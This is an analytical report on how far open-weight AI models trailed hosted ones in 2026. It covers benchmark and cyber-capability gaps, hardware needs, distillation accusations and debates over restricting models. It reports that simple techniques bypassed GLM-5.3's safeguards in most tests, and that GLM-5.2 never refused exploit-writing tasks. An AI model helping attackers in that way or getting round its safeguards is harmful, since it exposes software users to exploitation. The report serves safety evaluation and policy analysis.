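Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and hosted models as the time since a hosted model first reached the open-weight model's score. They differ in what they test and how strictly they compare the models.

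Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one general index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would have averaged six if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the earlier model.

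AISI tested only computer security. It gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and ran them in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months before it. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

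The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

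CAISI has measured both general ability and security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later security figure from Epoch for GLM-5.3.

| Measurer | Date (2026) | What it tested | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | The best on each day | 4 months on average |
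| CAISI | July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

These figures also depend on the day they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. It will shrink suddenly when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. A range of three to eight months describes the year better than any single number.

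### Why a general index and a security test can disagree

A general index averages many abilities, so a model can do well on it and still be poor at one of them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on another Artificial Analysis index, close to Claude Opus 5's 63. But Epoch's security index put the same model half a year behind. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the hosted models in security than in general ability.

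Progress in a single ability can also come in jumps. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in security ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its July figure does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Kimi K3 did not repeat them at first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never reached the most serious grade of attack in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best hosted models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. Yet Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the same month that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which produces the visible part of websites and apps.

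Another reason is that developers know the public benchmarks and can train for them. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives eight months, which is also CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on a set of tests that included two kept from developers. The match may be a coincidence, but public benchmarks fairly clearly understate the gap.

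The lag between open and hosted models can also stay the same in months while the difference in ability grows. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months. If the length of task that the best hosted models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If that length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

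All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they understate the lead developers have internally. The omission matters little to customers, who cannot use those models anyway.

### A free model still needs chips

Running a leading open-weight model takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active at any step, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. CAISI ran a version that stores each weight in one byte, so the weights fill about 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six could just hold the weights. A standard server with eight would have a third of its memory left for running the model.

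Other models are larger. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026), and Kimi K3 is larger still. Holding Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take at least 12 H200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, presumably for speed and to serve many users at once.

Most users don't have to own the hardware. They can rent a server by the hour or pay a company that already runs the model and charges by the request. They still depend on someone else's chips, but they can choose among many suppliers, none of which needs the original developer's consent. The power to refuse access has passed from the model developer to cloud companies and the governments that control chips.

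Smaller models weaken even that dependence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If the pattern still holds, an ability that only the best hosted models have in December 2026 could be available on a gaming computer by the end of 2027. But the finding concerns general benchmarks, and a small model may take longer to match a large one at a difficult speciality.

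### Distillation and the accusations

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes concern cases where the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids the practice. The student's developer still needs chips and a model that already works reasonably well, so distillation shortens the work of building a strong model but does not replace it.

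OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but published no figures. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they thought were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. DeepSeek answered in September 2025. It told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models.

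Anthropic gave numbers in February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The three companies did not respond to news organisations' first requests for comment. Outsiders cannot check the figures because only Anthropic has the account records. If the figures are right, MiniMax's campaign was more than 80 times the size of DeepSeek's, and a large customer might generate as much traffic as DeepSeek's did through normal use.

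The US government sided with the developers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information with American developers. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. Three US agencies issued the joint warning in September.

Developers can respond by closing accounts and exposing less of a model's working, but this is difficult to do perfectly. In October, Townsend reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) that researchers at Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation cheaper.

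### How much distillation contributed

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Training the same model with and without the copied answers would measure this directly, but no accused developer has published such a comparison.

The copied exchanges are probably more valuable than their volume suggests. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a developer would use them late in training, to teach an already knowledgeable model to reason or use tools, and at that stage a modest number of good examples can make a large difference.

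The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible, since hosted models usually refuse such work and so give a student model little to copy. But the result would be the same if the developer had simply put less effort into security. Kimi K3's strength in front-end coding is harder to attribute to copying, because Fable 5 had been on sale for barely five weeks when Kimi K3 beat it.

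Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) favors a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success, that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai and the university group it came from have released models in the same line since 2021. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence is consistent with distillation having saved some developers time and money without being the main source of their models' abilities. If so, stopping distillation completely would widen the gap, but nobody can say whether by weeks or months.

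### Whether restricting a hosted model buys time

By the autumn of 2026, two chief executives were publicly arguing about open models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more of them, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more cautious. Each has a commercial interest in his position, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to its own models.

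Anthropic's case rests on what it did with Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected defenders. The argument has three premises:

1. The hosted model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has.
2. The restriction keeps attackers from using it.
3. Defenders use the delay to fix what attackers would otherwise exploit.

The measured gap supports the first premise, but only for a few months at a time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that comparable models had arrived about five months after the company announced Mythos Preview. It describes GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the same kind, but Epoch's figure suggests that they may not be equally good. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and a gap of six to seven months would match it with models from January or February, before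 Mythos Preview came out. The delay may therefore have been somewhat longer than Anthropic says.

The April breach showed that restriction worked imperfectly, but hosted models still seem much harder to misuse than open ones. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. One might discount this result because Anthropic was testing a competitor, but CAISI, which sells nothing, found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exploit-writing tasks. AISI also met little resistance in its tests of open models.

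The third premise is the weakest. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but a flaw remains useful to attackers until the repair reaches people's computers, so the remedy is to deliver repairs faster. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered.

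The benefit of a restriction is therefore roughly the gap minus the time defenders need. If the gap is five months and a software company takes two to find flaws, repair them and deliver the fixes, it finishes with three months to spare. A hospital whose equipment gets one update a year gains nothing unless the update falls within the five months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open release named Papadatos similarly argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. AISI's figures imply that the time available has been shrinking, since the gap it measured through most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

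### Whether restriction undermines safety

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against a different measure, restricting the open-weight models themselves. Gomes starts from the premise that people who are denied a model turn instead to foreign providers, unofficial tools or smuggled chips, where nobody monitors their use.

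How far restrictions push users to open-weight models depends on how much capability those users lose by moving. For ordinary work the gap is three or four months of progress, which most people would accept to avoid a restriction. On the hardest security tasks in July 2026, the best hosted models had 20 successes in 41, while Kimi K3 had none, so an attacker who moved would have a much worse tool. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools, but office workers who want a convenient chatbot are a poor guide to what attackers will do.

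His second premise is that retraining can remove refusals from both open and hosted models, because many developers let customers retrain hosted ones. This is correct, but the risks are not equal. The developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data, test the retrained model and shut it down. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall an open model's weights after they are published.

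Gomes is more persuasive about who is harmed by restriction. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. Governments elsewhere cannot train a leading model, and a small open-weight one may be the only kind they can run under their own control. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the dangers of open weights but concedes that they help safety researchers. They also helped Hugging Face when the hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

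The last premise is that governments should control the hardware instead, with chips that attest to what they are running, flexHEG-style guarantees and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The measured gap between open and hosted models counts against Gomes here. Open models trail by three to eight months, while self-metering chips are five and a half to eight years from being common, by the estimate Ansari cites. Open-weight developers could therefore match the hosted models of the day at least eight times before the hardware was ready. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older chips. Models that run on ordinary computers would stay outside such a system for even longer.

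But he describes a second option, in which governments restrict access and offer a monitored alternative, such as subsidised use of cloud services. This option needs no new chips and is close to what a hosted model with vetted customers already provides, so the two sides disagree less than the title of his paper suggests.

A ban on dangerous open models would be hard to make effective. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that American law could cover the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them, which would keep the models from most ordinary users. It says the law could not easily cover foreign companies and data centres, and suggests an agreement with China to deal with those. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models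 for security risks reportedly exclude open ones.

For now, developers decide whether and how long to delay publishing a model's weights. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to finish some tests and warn a few software companies, but it is far less than the roughly five months defenders had with Mythos Preview.
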